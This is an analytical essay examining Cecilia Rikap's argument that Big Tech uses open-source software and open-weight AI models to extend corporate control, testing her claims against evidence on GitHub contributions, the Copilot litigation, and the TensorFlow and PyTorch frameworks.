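# Cecilia Rikap on open-source software and open AI models as instruments of Big Tech control

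## Rikap's theory of corporate control and the place of open source in it

Cecilia Rikap is an Argentine economist at University College London who studies how large companies gain control over knowledge and profit from it. Her books include *The Digital Innovation Race* (2021), written with the economist Bengt-Åke Lundvall, and *The Rulers* (2026), about the power of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

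Big Tech (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple) publishes a good deal of open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use, change and pass on under a licence. Some of these firms also release AI models that anyone can download. Rikap argues that these free releases usually tighten the firms' hold on the industry. She objects to openness on terms that corporations set, and favours open AI that public institutions would run.

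### Intellectual monopoly and control beyond ownership

Rikap's theory starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same piece of knowledge at once, anywhere, without using it up. In *Capitalism as Usual?*, an essay for the *New Left Review*, Rikap (2023) treats property as a relation between people who have a thing and people who need it but lack it. A firm that manages to exclude others from a piece of knowledge can therefore do so worldwide and in any industry.

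Economists have long accepted that an innovator earns extra profit until competitors copy the innovation. Rikap calls the extra profit that comes from controlling access to knowledge or data "intellectual rent", and she thinks that for some firms it no longer runs out. These firms hold off imitators with patents, secrecy and exclusive data, and keep spending on research to stay ahead. She calls such a firm an "intellectual monopoly" because it keeps turning knowledge and data made with or by others into its own intangible assets. These are non-physical things that the firm controls and profits from, such as knowledge, data, code and brands. The contribution of others is important to the definition because, on her account, a few firms collect most of the profit even though universities, start-ups and customers do a lot of the work.

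A firm can do this without buying the organisations it draws on. Rikap calls this control beyond ownership. In *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024), a report for the British think tank Common Wealth, she explains it through franchising, which is common in the hotel trade. The franchisor owns the brand, business methods, registered designs and any patented machinery. The local operator legally owns the business but has to take the whole package at prices the franchisor sets and pay a share of gross revenue. Rikap sees the same relation between a digital platform and the independent developers who write apps for it.

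Rikap and Lundvall (2020), in *Big Tech, knowledge predation and the implications for development*, describe Google, Amazon and Microsoft as each running a "corporate innovation system", a network of formally independent firms and research institutions. The dominant firm sets the general direction and shares knowledge selectively with the other participants, who carry the economic risk. Open source fits this theory because publishing some code while withholding the rest is a form of selective sharing.

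### From free software to open-weight models

Rikap's history of open source is short. Schrape (2017) gives a fuller one in *Open Source Projects as Incubators of Innovation*, beginning in the 1950s, when computer makers and users developed programs together and hardly anyone thought of software as a separate product. That changed from the end of the 1960s, partly because of antitrust proceedings against IBM. By the early 1980s, most companies withheld the source code of the programs they sold, so customers could run them but not change them. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced a free operating system in 1983 and set up the Free Software Foundation in 1985. The General Public License followed in 1989. It is a copyleft licence, which means that anyone who distributes software built on the code must keep that software free on the same terms.

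Rikap says that copyleft kept free code out of paid software. This is slightly inaccurate, because the licence lets a seller charge for copies and forbids only closing the code. But she is mostly right, because a company can't easily sell a closed-source product built on code it has to share.

In 1998 a group of developers around Eric Raymond decided that the term "free software" sounded too political for business and introduced "open source" instead. Rikap says the movement voted for the new name, but according to Schrape one group chose it and the Free Software Foundation never endorsed it. The two sides disagreed about more than the name, as Stallman's regarded closed software as a social problem, while Raymond's regarded open development as a better way to make programs. Permissive licences, such as Apache, suited companies better than copyleft did because they let a firm build the code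 into paid, closed products.

Large firms went from opposing open source to investing in it. Rikap recalls that Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, called the open-source operating system Linux "a cancer" in 2001. In 2018 Microsoft paid $7.5 billion for GitHub, the largest platform for open-source development.

She presents this as the capture of a movement that arose to resist companies like Microsoft and IBM. Schrape's evidence supports the outcome she describes better than her account of how it came about. Sony and Hewlett-Packard were already sponsoring the Free Software Foundation in 1988, before the General Public License existed, and he concludes that the line between free and commercial development was never clear-cut. He also cites a 2016 count in which paid programmers made more than 85 per cent of the updates to the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system.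 But companies can pay contributors without controlling a project, and Schrape separates projects that corporations lead from several kinds that they don't, including communities of equals. Rikap's argument is most plausible for projects that one company starts and steers, and it would be a stretch to apply it to open source as a whole.

The term "open source" fits AI models poorly. A programmer who has the source code of an ordinary program can see how it works, change any part and rebuild it. What an AI model can do depends mostly on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. An open-weight model lets anyone download these weights, but usually not the training data. Without the data, users can run the model and train it further, but they can't rebuild it from scratch or inspect what it was trained on. Companies often call such models open source anyway. Rikap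 argues in the Common Wealth report that withholding the data keeps rivals from imitating the model quickly.

### The argument in steps

The same report asks whether open source could free AI from Big Tech, and answers that it could not. Put in order, the reasons run roughly like this:

1. A firm releases a piece of technology that it can spare, and keeps secret the pieces that its advantage rests on. Sometimes rivals could have been developing the same piece, and giving it away neutralises them.
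2. Outsiders improve the piece and build on it. Most of them are not on the payroll, so the firm gets improvements and early feedback for free. Its own engineers also tend to like open source, which helps with hiring.
3. The piece becomes a standard. Developers write products that fit it, and the firm can keep its lead by releasing something newer before the old version falls behind.
4. The firm earns from complements that it keeps closed. A complement is a product that gains value when people use another one, as cloud computing does when AI models spread. Rikap's classic example is Android, Google's free phone system, where the money comes from fees in the app shop.

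Evidence could refute much of this. Anyone can count a project's outside contributors and measure their share of the work. Surveys and download figures can show whether a tool has become a standard. Claims about earnings from complements can also be tested, but less easily, because a firm's cloud sales might have grown just as fast without the free release.

The claim that firms release only what they can spare is harder to test, because anything a company gave away can be called spare afterwards. A fair test would require naming beforehand which assets the company's profits depend on.

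The number of users also doesn't show whether a company that profits from open-source software controls the people who use it. A developer might build a product with a free Google tool and never pay Google anything. If the tool has a permissive licence, the developer can copy the code, start a separate version (a "fork") and ignore Google from then on. Whether Google controls the developer depends on how hard it would be to leave in practice, which could mean retraining staff, rewriting products and losing updates. Rikap tends to assume that leaving is hard, but the difficulty probably varies a lot from one project to another.

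Others described the strategy of mixing open and closed components well before Rikap. *How open is open enough?* (2003), an article on competition between computer platforms, examined three established vendors that tried to gain the advantages of open source while retaining control. It described a trade-off between wide adoption and the ability to keep the returns. Rikap adds an account of how people outside the firm supply work and end up dependent on it. She says less about the returns a company gives up when it publishes something valuable.

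### From *The Digital Innovation Race* to *The Rulers*

Rikap and Lundvall first made the argument in 2021, in a section of about three pages titled "Profiting from Open-Source Software and App Developers". It sits between sections on outsourced research and on buying or investing in smaller companies, so open source appeared there as one of several ways to profit from outsiders' work. In the 2023 essay, Rikap put more stress on standards, arguing that a firm that sets the norms for writing code ends up deciding what counts as valid knowledge in the field. The 2024 Common Wealth report devoted a whole section to open source and extended the argument to AI models.

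In *The Rulers*, Rikap draws on broader evidence, including 112 interviews with people at the largest companies in the world. She also uses data on patents, open source and AI conferences, as well as on takeovers and venture capital. But the publisher's description gives no findings on open source and the reviews focus on the cloud, so the 2024 report is still the source to use for her argument about free software and models.

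Reviewers have mostly discussed the general theory. Christiaens, in *Big Tech and the rise of intellectual monopolies*, contrasts older monopolies, which tried to own their whole supply chain, with firms that coordinate nominally independent but subordinate organisations. Critical Takes' *Knowledge predators* (2026), a very favourable review, describes knowledge as flowing one way, from these peripheral organisations to the firms at the centre. Open source fits that description poorly, because code also flows outwards. The theory can accommodate it only if what the firm gets back is worth more than what it gives away, and that has to be shown case by case.

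The focus has also narrowed to fewer companies. The 2021 book followed five American and four Chinese companies, while *The Rulers* uses its title only for the three cloud giants, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power, software and AI models over the internet. Rikap explained why in an interview, Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026). An intellectual monopoly can hold a chokepoint, which is control over a specific market. It can also have a panopticon, which lets it monitor the information that people and organisations create and exchange across a network, and use what it sees to plan and organise what others do.

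In Rikap's scheme, Nvidia has a chokepoint because it designs the most advanced AI chips, but its power centres on one kind of product, and many of its chips end up in the cloud giants' data centres. Unilever's sales of many brands in many markets give it a limited panopticon. Only Amazon, Microsoft and Google combine several chokepoints with the widest panopticon in Western capitalism. Rikap takes Nvidia's recent attempts to build its own cloud as a sign of how much the cloud matters.

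The four steps don't show that a cloud giant can profit from an open-source release in which it played no part, because a free AI model still has to run on somebody's computers. Meta has released a great deal but has no public cloud to rent out, and Rikap counts it among the intellectual monopolies but not among the rulers.

Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026) puts the three firms' share of the global public cloud market at around 65 per cent. It also quotes the book's claim that they are capable of "controlling nearly every organization and nation reliant on AI", and calls it bold, which is fair because three companies that share two thirds of a market may still compete for customers. The Common Wealth report also acknowledges in a note that clients who use several clouds gain bargaining power, although they lose the cost savings of using one. Rikap argues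 that start-ups do not have this option.

### Could anything count against the theory?

In her 2023 essay, Rikap argues that two seemingly opposite moves by Apple and Microsoft both strengthen a monopoly by making it harder for others to catch up. Apple restricted access to users' data in 2021, when it made other companies' apps ask permission before collecting it. Microsoft embraced openness when it bought GitHub.

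The Common Wealth report treats investment in a similar way. By February 2024 Google was among the top five investors in 2,445 companies, which Rikap reads as a means of control. Apple was among the top five in only 16, but she suggests that it controls others in a more closed way, not that it is weaker. If publishing, withholding, investing and not investing all confirm the theory, it is hard to see what a company could do that would count as evidence against it.

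The best reply based on her texts is that the theory is about results, and that a firm will use openness or secrecy, whichever benefits it more. Her reading of Apple does rest on a checkable fact, which is that Apple limited the data other companies could collect but not the data it collected itself. If Apple had also cut its own data collection, her reading would have been wrong.

Rikap also found that between 2012 and 2021 Microsoft wrote 88 per cent of its 15,170 scientific publications with outside co-authors, but shared ownership of only 518 of its 35,233 patents, or about 1.5 per cent. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives what she calls a knowledge appropriation indicator, which is just under 60 for Microsoft. If Microsoft shared its patents as often as its papers, the indicator would be 1, and the charge of appropriation would have much less support.

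So the theory could, in principle, be proved wrong. But the indicator is rough, because a paper and a patent may concern different work, and rivals can read the papers too. It also does not apply to open source, where the licence lets everyone use the code.

Her definition of intellectual rent suggests a better test for free releases. Ordinary innovation rents end when competitors catch up, and an intellectual monopoly is supposed to prevent that. A release would therefore count against her theory if it let rivals catch up and cut into the firm's profits, with no closed complement to make up the loss. A project that outside contributors steered against the company's wishes would also count against it. Neither the essay nor the Common Wealth report states these conditions, and without something like them the objection stands.

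## GitHub and the work of outside contributors

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. It opened in 2008 and runs on Git, a free program for tracking changes to code that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, released in 2005. In *The Emerging Artifacts of Centralized Open-Code*, Choksi, Mandel and colleagues (2024) describe today's open-source development as extremely centralised on GitHub. GitHub passed 100 million registered users in 2023, and its nearest competitor has less than a third as many.

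Each project on GitHub has a repository, which holds its files and a record of every earlier version. Someone who finds a fault in vscode, Microsoft's code editor, can report it in a public thread called an issue. They can also copy the repository, fix the fault in the copy and send Microsoft a pull request, a proposal to adopt the change. Maintainers review the proposal and may reject it. If they accept it, the change enters the project as one or more commits, or recorded changes to the files.

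The maintainers of a company's own project usually work for the company, so anyone may propose a change but the company has the final say. Google and Meta have also required outsiders to sign an agreement about the rights to the code they contribute. In *Employees of the web giants contribute most to open source software*, Muselli, Zacchiroli and colleagues (2021) point out that such agreements can allow a company to change the licence later.

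Rikap claims that companies get unpaid improvements to the code they release, and that buying GitHub allowed Microsoft to harvest the code of its open-source projects and train Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Microsoft paid $7.5 billion for GitHub, 30 times its annual recurring revenue, and Choksi and colleagues say that observers widely saw the purchase as strategic.

### Rikap's figures for 2018

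In the Common Wealth report, Rikap supports the first claim with figures for 2018. She writes that 59 per cent of contributors to vscode did not work for Microsoft. For react-native, Facebook's toolkit for building apps, 83 per cent did not work for Facebook, and for TensorFlow, Google's library for building AI models, 41 per cent did not work for Google. In a footnote, she cites Octoverse, GitHub's annual report, and says that later editions lack the information needed to update the figures.

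The footnote doesn't explain the calculation, but all three results can be reproduced from published numbers. InfoQ (2018), a news site for programmers, reported how many people contributed to each project that year. GitHub (2018) listed the organisations whose employees contributed most to open source.

| Project | Contributors to the project | Owner's figure in GitHub's list, for all open-source projects | Remainder |
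|---|---|---|---|
| vscode | 19,000 | 7,700 | 59% |
| react-native | 10,000 | 1,700 | 83% |
| TensorFlow | 9,300 | 5,500 | 41% |

Three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. If Rikap calculated the percentages this way, they don't measure what she says they do. GitHub's list covers code that employees contributed to any open-source repository, so subtracting its figure counts every Microsoft employee on the list as a contributor to vscode. But Tidelift, an open-source software company, found people with Microsoft addresses contributing to more than 8,000 projects that Microsoft didn't own. The real share of outsiders among vscode's contributors was therefore probably higher than 59 per cent, so the mistake seems to work against Rikap's argument.

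A bigger problem is that the percentage of contributors who are outsiders doesn't show how much of the work they do. In a hypothetical project with ten contributors, four are employees of the company that owns it and make 180 commits between them, while the other six are outsiders who make 20 in total. Outsiders are then 60 per cent of the contributors but make only 10 per cent of the commits.

Many of the people in GitHub's totals probably wrote no code. GitHub counted 9,300 contributors to TensorFlow in a single year, but researchers who later examined the project's whole history up to September 2022 found only about 3,600 people who had committed code. The others presumably reported bugs, commented or proposed changes that the project never accepted.

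### Who writes the code

Commits are a better measure of the work. In the week Microsoft announced the GitHub purchase, Tidelift calculated that outsiders had made 26 per cent of the commits to vscode, which is a substantial share, but Microsoft's own staff had done most of the work.

In *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*, Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) studied Google's TensorFlow, Meta's PyTorch, and Transformers, a model library from the start-up Hugging Face. They removed commits by bots and identified contributors' employers from email addresses, GitHub profiles and internet searches. In each project the owner's staff made about 80 per cent of the commits each year, and other companies made 10 to 20 per cent. Google employed 47.6 per cent of TensorFlow's contributors but accounted for 85 per cent of the commits. The researchers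 excluded people with fewer than five commits, so they missed some of the smallest contributions.

Counting lines of code instead of commits gives a different result. Google's share of the lines in TensorFlow was only 34 per cent, while Meta's share in PyTorch was 84 per cent. Neither measure is very good, because a commit can be anything from a corrected typo to a major feature, and one imported file can add thousands of lines. But the TensorFlow figure is a reason not to dismiss Rikap's claim based on commits alone.

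Outsiders also do useful work besides writing code. GitHub's *How companies are investing in open source* examined outsiders' activity in company-led projects, including vscode, PyTorch and react-native, in 2022. Most of it consisted of comments, questions, issues and reviews of other people's changes, while employees contributed code at a much higher rate. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and sells its services to companies, so it has an interest in advertising large outside communities, but this finding does little to serve that interest. A good bug report can be more useful than a small code change, because no company can test its software on every user's machine. Rikap's point about early feedback is therefore better supported than the idea that outsiders write most of the improvements.

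The evidence is more mixed outside company-owned projects. In *Co-producing industrial public goods on GitHub*, O'Neil, Muselli and colleagues (2024) traced commits by company employees to active repositories and found that paid workers contributed more, but that volunteers still played a significant role. The Ford Foundation's *Mapping the co-production of digital infrastructure by peer projects and firms* (2020) summarises the team's research, which drew on email addresses in 135 leading repositories. Company employees wrote 73 per cent of the 340,000 commits to Linux, the largest project in the sample. The true paid share may be higher, because employees who use private addresses can be counted as volunteers.

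The network study *Who makes open source code?* (2024) also found that most public repositories depend on a small core of specialised repositories and users. Individuals and open-source organisations were more common in that core than private companies, whose influence was indirect but consistent. This matters for the free-labour argument because counting commits may understate the importance of a volunteer who maintains one widely used component.

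### Who pays the outsiders

Someone who contributes to TensorFlow but doesn't work for Google may still be paid to do so. Osborne and colleagues found significant contributions to TensorFlow from Nvidia, Intel and IBM. Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Google contributed to PyTorch.

The researchers also interviewed ten developers from outside companies. Chipmakers contributed because customers might buy a competitor's chips if a popular framework ran badly on their own. One developer said the team's first goal was "to make sure that PyTorch works well on our GPUs", the processors that the developer's employer sold. Other interviewees worked for contractors to which a company had outsourced development. The researchers had written to 350 people to get these ten interviews, so the answers may not be typical.

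These findings weaken the claim of free labour but don't refute it. Google still gets code from Nvidia's programmers without paying them, but Nvidia pays them and expects to earn the money back by selling chips. That looks more like a trade between two powerful companies than the appropriation of unpaid work. Rikap's phrase "a community of developers willing to work for free" describes some outside contributors well, but it hardly fits programmers whose employers pay them to contribute.

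The evidence of unpaid work is clearer in projects that no technology company owns. Cai, O'Neil and Zacchiroli (2025), in *University Rents Enabling Corporate Innovation*, analysed 8,924 repositories of add-on packages for R, a free programming language for statistics. Academic researchers and people with no known affiliation owned the most repositories and were the most active contributors. Researchers also helped company employees with problems without being paid by the companies.

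Cai and colleagues build on Rikap's work and argue that Big Tech profits from "university rents". Many of the researchers who write R packages presumably draw university salaries, so universities pay part of the cost of developing them. But companies can use R packages whether or not they have released any code themselves, so the study supports Rikap's wider theory that firms profit from knowledge made by others more than her claim about what they gain from their own releases.

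### Hiring and keeping developers

Rikap argues that companies also use open source to compete for staff. Letting employees take part keeps them more satisfied and makes it easier to work with academics and engineers elsewhere.

*The Private Value of Open Source Innovation*, a study of listed companies' activity on GitHub, suggests that employees may want to share their code to build a reputation. It also suggests that companies can look for talented people among outside contributors, who will be easier to integrate because they already know the company's systems. GitHub also lists potential hires among the benefits for companies.

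All this is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to judge because the companies that publish the most code also tend to pay well. The benefit also isn't exclusive, since Microsoft's competitors can see a programmer's public record of good work on vscode as easily as Microsoft can.

### Copilot and the code behind it

Rikap's second claim is about code that other people published. Copilot, which GitHub developed with OpenAI and first released in 2021, writes blocks of code in response to a programmer's prompts. Customers pay a subscription for it. In a lawsuit, programmers who had published code on GitHub alleged that Copilot was trained on billions of lines of public code, including "all available public GitHub repositories".

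Much of that code carried open-source licences, which allow reuse on certain conditions. One of the most common conditions is attribution, which requires any copy or derivative to include the licence with the author's name and copyright notice. The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word, without the notices.

Copilot fits Rikap's idea of an intellectual monopoly fairly well, because Microsoft helped turn other people's work into a product it sells. But it's less clear that Microsoft needed to own GitHub to do this. Choksi and colleagues note that nearly all recent code-writing models were trained on code from GitHub, and other developers can collect public repositories too. So the purchase did not give Microsoft exclusive use of the public code, and exclusion is central to Rikap's theory.

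Owning GitHub may also have helped Microsoft because the site holds data on how users interact. Choksi and colleagues attribute Copilot to GitHub's data, Microsoft's computing power and OpenAI's expertise. But Microsoft probably didn't buy GitHub with Copilot in mind, since it made the purchase the year before it first invested in OpenAI.

The legal dispute is unresolved. The programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022 (Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan, 2024, *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI*). After two rounds of dismissals and amendments, three claims were left. Two were for breach of contract, and the third relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law that forbids removing or altering copyright information, such as the author's name, on a copy of a work.

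On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the third claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). The judges accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury. But they held that Copilot does not remove a notice from an existing copy, because it creates a new work that never had one. They declined to consider a separate argument about Copilot's input rather than its output, because the programmers had forfeited it. They did not decide the two contract claims, so the ruling leaves open whether the companies broke the licences.

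The technology industry has presented the ruling as a broader victory than it was. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies that had filed a brief in the case, claimed in the headline of *Doe v. Github* (2026) that the court "saves AI Training". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that also filed a brief, welcomed the ruling for a different reason. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, its writer Mullin (2026) called it a big win for internet users and programmers because the court had refused to turn a narrow provision into a new source of copyright liability.

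### Who gains from released code

Rikap says less about what outsiders get in return. A volunteer who fixes a bug in vscode gets a better editor, and so does everyone else who uses it. The code also remains available if the owner changes. When Oracle acquired the MySQL database by buying Sun Microsystems in 2010, members of the community built their own open-source version, MariaDB.

ITIF's *Tip of the Iceberg* makes this objection on a larger scale. ITIF, an American think tank that campaigns against breaking up or restricting Big Tech, argues that these firms' research and open releases benefit competitors, universities and society by more than the firms themselves earn. One of its examples is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which produced 200 million structures that researchers can use for free. This shows that outsiders can gain a great deal,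 but not that they gain more than the companies do across all their releases.

Rikap could accept most of this, but she argues that Big Tech can combine the released code with the pieces it keeps secret. A start-up and Google may both gain from downloading the same code, but Google gains more because only it can connect the code to its own data, closed software and data centres.

The cloud makes this inequality easier to see. Most copyleft licences require a company to publish its changes only if it distributes the software. In *The open-source world is more and more closed*, an ALAI article openly hostile to Big Tech, O'Neil's team explains that a company can avoid this requirement by improving free code, running it on its own servers and selling customers remote access. A stricter licence, the Affero General Public License, closes this gap, and the team reports that Google has banned it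 from its products. The ban suggests that outsiders' licence terms can still limit what a large company can do with their code.

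## TensorFlow and PyTorch as industry standards

Rikap uses Android as her model of how a company can profit from free code. Google published the phone system's code, manufacturers adopted it, and it now runs nearly every smartphone except the iPhone. Google also persuaded manufacturers to install Google Play, its closed app store. Rikap writes in the Common Wealth report that app developers take the economic risk while Google collects a fee on every sale, or on the advertising if the app is free.

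Rikap argues that much the same happened with TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two best-known machine-learning frameworks, as with Android. Android supports her argument because Google kept a closed product, the Google Play app shop, that most manufacturers and developers felt they needed. Google's fees depend more on Play than on Android's free code. Amazon built its Fire tablets on that code but used its own app shop, so Google received no Play fees from those devices. TensorFlow and PyTorch have no obvious equivalent of Google Play.

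### What a framework does

A machine-learning framework is a library of code for building and training AI models. Most of these models are neural networks, which are long chains of calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process.

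Nobody could work out those effects by hand for a large model, and the formulas change whenever someone redesigns the network. PyTorch does this mathematics automatically. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, say it differs from ordinary numerical software in this and in making training efficient on different kinds of chips and across many machines.

Developers tend to use the same few frameworks because much of a framework's benefit comes from its other users. Someone who picks a popular framework can reuse published research code and hire people who already know the tool. Other companies also build on it. For example, Hugging Face's Transformers library works with PyTorch, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer preconfigured PyTorch environments on their clouds.

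A free release doesn't guarantee any of this. Microsoft published a framework too, called CNTK, and it never attracted a comparable following.

### From free code to cloud sales

Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, and Facebook, now Meta, followed with PyTorch about a year later. According to Rikap, the free release led to wide adoption, and developers who had learned the framework then wrote products compatible with it. Those products worked especially well with the firm's platforms, so demand for the platforms grew, above all for the cloud.

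The early steps are easy to confirm. According to *Towards Understanding Open and Coopetitive Platform Ecosystems*, a 2025 case study of TensorFlow, Google supplied tutorials, videos, trained models and some free computing time. ITPro's *Meta passes PyTorch ownership to Linux Foundation* reported that more than 18,000 organisations had used PyTorch by the time Meta transferred it to the foundation in 2022.

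The last step is much less certain. Google gains if TensorFlow leads people to rent its cloud or the AI chips it designs, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). But Google also had to make TensorFlow run well on competitors' chips, which helped Nvidia, the market leader, sell chips. Contributors told Osborne and colleagues that Google worked with Nvidia because TensorFlow might otherwise have lost users to PyTorch.

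The TensorFlow case study reaches a similar conclusion after tracing which companies' developers edited the code together. Its results suggest that a company gives up intellectual property when it releases software openly but can enlarge the market for complements, and that competitors often feel forced to join in, as the chipmakers did. Nvidia began contributing heavily in 2017.

Neither study measures how much revenue TensorFlow brought Google. The Common Wealth report says Google's share of the cloud market almost doubled between 2017 and 2023, to 11 per cent. But TensorFlow was losing ground to PyTorch for much of that time, so its popularity probably wasn't the main reason for that growth.

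PyTorch fits the mechanism less well, because Meta had no public cloud to sell when Rikap wrote. Meta seems to gain mainly from access to other people's work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told shareholders in 2023 that the framework's wide use had "been very valuable for us", because Meta could more easily use outside research written in PyTorch. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) called PyTorch the company's primary framework for research and products. Meta's leaders have said that control over the technology's future was a reason for their original investment, which is close to what Rikap would expect.

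The extra sales go mostly to other companies. One PyTorch contributor told Osborne and colleagues that Amazon had a reason to help because "everyone wants to buy their servers to train their models", and that Nvidia had a similar one. Rikap could answer that Big Tech owns the clouds either way, but her mechanism doesn't explain why the company that pays for most of PyTorch's development would keep paying when others collect the cloud revenue. A better explanation is that the company gets cheaper access to useful research.

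### How PyTorch overtook TensorFlow

Horace He's 2019 survey of frameworks, which Yue and Nagle cite, found PyTorch dominant in research and TensorFlow in industry. By April 2025, Yue and Nagle were reporting that almost 70 per cent of machine-learning papers with published code used PyTorch. That figure covers only research, but they describe PyTorch as arguably the most popular framework overall.

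On GitHub, however, TensorFlow had 168,000 stars in September 2022 and PyTorch had 58,600. Users star a project to bookmark or recommend it. Stars accumulate over the years, and people rarely remove them when they switch tools, so star counts are a poor measure of current use.

Google's programmers made 1,614 commits to PyTorch projects between April 2020 and September 2023. Almost all of these were to make PyTorch, which Google's competitor Meta had created, run efficiently on Google's TPUs. Meta's programmers made only 247 commits to TensorFlow projects in the same period.

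Yue and Nagle attribute PyTorch's success to its ease of use and strong supporting tools. This is awkward for Rikap's claim that a firm can keep its lead by releasing newer tools. Google released TensorFlow 2 in 2019 and still lost its lead. It has also developed JAX, another framework, whose following Yue and Nagle say may be comparable to those of the two leaders. A newer release gives a company another chance, but developers may still prefer a competitor's product.

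A framework can lose its place as the standard even with Google's resources behind it. Many researchers switched from TensorFlow to PyTorch within a few years, perhaps because they often start new projects and have little old code to rewrite. Industry was slower to move, which may have been because businesses with working products built on TensorFlow had more to lose by switching.

But the standard passed to another giant, Meta. PyTorch descends partly from Torch, a framework that came out of academia, yet Meta's version became dominant. This history suggests that it takes a very rich company to turn a framework into a standard, but not that the company can then keep its position, which Rikap's idea of a lasting intellectual monopoly would require.

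### Control inside a company's own project

Rikap's argument is also about who decides what happens to the code. Osborne and colleagues mapped co-operation between companies in TensorFlow, PyTorch and Transformers up to September 2022. They linked two companies if their developers had changed the same file during the same release cycle. In TensorFlow and PyTorch, many outside companies were linked to one another. In Transformers, most links were to Hugging Face, whose staff had made 91 per cent of the commits.

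Power can be unequal even in a spread-out network of programmers. Developers from outside companies described regular private meetings at which Meta and selected chipmakers exchanged plans for future releases. One of them said there was a lot "you will just not know as an outsider". Another had helped with one part of TensorFlow without ever seeing the plan for the whole, because Google developed it internally. Contributors generally found Meta more welcoming than Google, but Meta still settled disputes between them. A developer recalled that when AMD's bugs slowed the team down, the team would ask Meta to keep AMD to its own part of the code.

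The largest contributor to PyTorch after Meta was Quansight, a software consultancy that Meta had hired to work on it. Quansight's programmers chose many of their own tasks, but their job was to carry out Meta's goals.

All this supports Rikap's claim that the releasing firm stays in control, at least while it runs the project. But the firm can't take back code it has already released. Hugging Face, for example, moved text-generation-inference, its software for running language models, from the permissive Apache licence to a restrictive one without consulting contributors. A handful of companies forked the project in response and kept working on it together. A fork of PyTorch would be much harder to maintain, because Meta's engineers do most of the work.

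### Giving code away to weaken rivals

Rikap adds that companies sometimes release software because potential rivals could be developing it too. This is plausible for frameworks, since a start-up would struggle to charge for one when Google and Meta give theirs away. But it is very hard to prove, because there is no record of a product that nobody built. Rikap names no company that TensorFlow or PyTorch drove out of the market.

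*Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) provides some evidence about motives. It examines 43 AI projects that companies and other organisations donated between 2018 and 2022 to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that acts as a neutral host for open-source projects. Osborne read the donors' proposals and announcements, sent the maintainers a questionnaire, and interviewed ten of them and two members of the foundation's staff.

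Maintainers of 16 projects answered the questionnaire. All said attracting new contributors was an important reason for the donation, 88 per cent named wider adoption, and 63 per cent named influence over industry standards. One maintainer expected "a community helping us achieve our own goals". This fits Rikap's view that companies use openness to get work and influence from outsiders. But others said they had rejected poor contributions or had to spend time and money training newcomers.

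Several interviewees thought Meta had donated PyTorch to drive out TensorFlow, and one called the move "a death knell". They were guessing, because they worked on other projects and no PyTorch maintainer answered the questionnaire. TensorFlow was already free, so Meta couldn't undercut its price, but Google stood to lose influence over the tool most researchers used.

Osborne, who had worked for the Linux Foundation as a research contractor, concludes that companies give up control of a project in exchange for benefits they hope to receive. One maintainer doubted how much control they give up, because donated projects "are still driven by the main inventors".

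### PyTorch after the handover

In September 2022 Meta transferred PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation. The transfer is a good test of whether a company can control software it no longer owns, because Meta remained PyTorch's largest contributor.

To study participation, Yue and Nagle recorded which of 4,138 contributors, 1,402 of them from Meta, made commits in each month from April 2020 to September 2023. They treated the six months before the announcement as a transition because Meta had already told a few companies about its plans. Anyone could use PyTorch for free before and after the handover, so the main change was in who could decide its future.

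Their regression results imply that the chance of an outside company's contributor making a commit in a given month rose from about 11 per cent before the transition to 15 per cent after the handover. The increase is statistically significant for the transition but not for the period that followed. It came from chipmakers, whose contributors' chance rose from about 10 per cent to about 20 per cent, an increase that is significant in both periods. Cloud providers and app developers contributed no more than before. The percentage increases in the paper look smaller than these figures, mainly because Yue and Nagle divide by the later level instead of the earlier one.

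Yue and Nagle attribute the difference to what each group stood to lose. A chipmaker has to write special code to make PyTorch run on its chips, and that work would be wasted if Meta later dropped support for them. An app developer relies only on PyTorch's general commands, which rarely change much, and can keep using the free code whatever Meta decides. Chipmakers therefore had more reason to hold back while Meta was in charge.

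OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after the handover, so the AI boom might have caused the increase instead. Yue and Nagle checked this against TensorFlow, where chipmakers' participation didn't rise relative to other companies'. The comparison is imperfect because outside companies were already losing interest in TensorFlow, but it makes the boom a less likely explanation.

Meta's own participation rose before the announcement and fell sharply afterwards, leaving the project with almost no net gain. Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, although this finding is hardly favorable to the foundation.

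The chipmakers' response is some of the best evidence for Rikap's claim, because it suggests that Meta's control was strong enough to discourage other large companies from contributing. It also suggests that the chipmakers believed the handover had weakened that control, since they would otherwise have had little reason to change their behaviour.

Still, Meta kept considerable practical influence. PyTorch's public code was technically a copy of a version inside Meta, and as late as July 2024 only Meta employees could complete the final step of adding a change. The original maintainers stayed in charge of technical decisions, and Meta's staff made more than 70 per cent of the commits over the study period.

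The PyTorch Foundation's board votes on business matters and broad strategy. The board began with Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD, and later added Intel, IBM, Hugging Face, Huawei and others. In April 2025 the foundation began to host projects besides PyTorch, according to its publication *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*. Its executive director is now Mark Collier, a founder of the open-source cloud project OpenStack, as the foundation announced in *The Next Chapter Together*.

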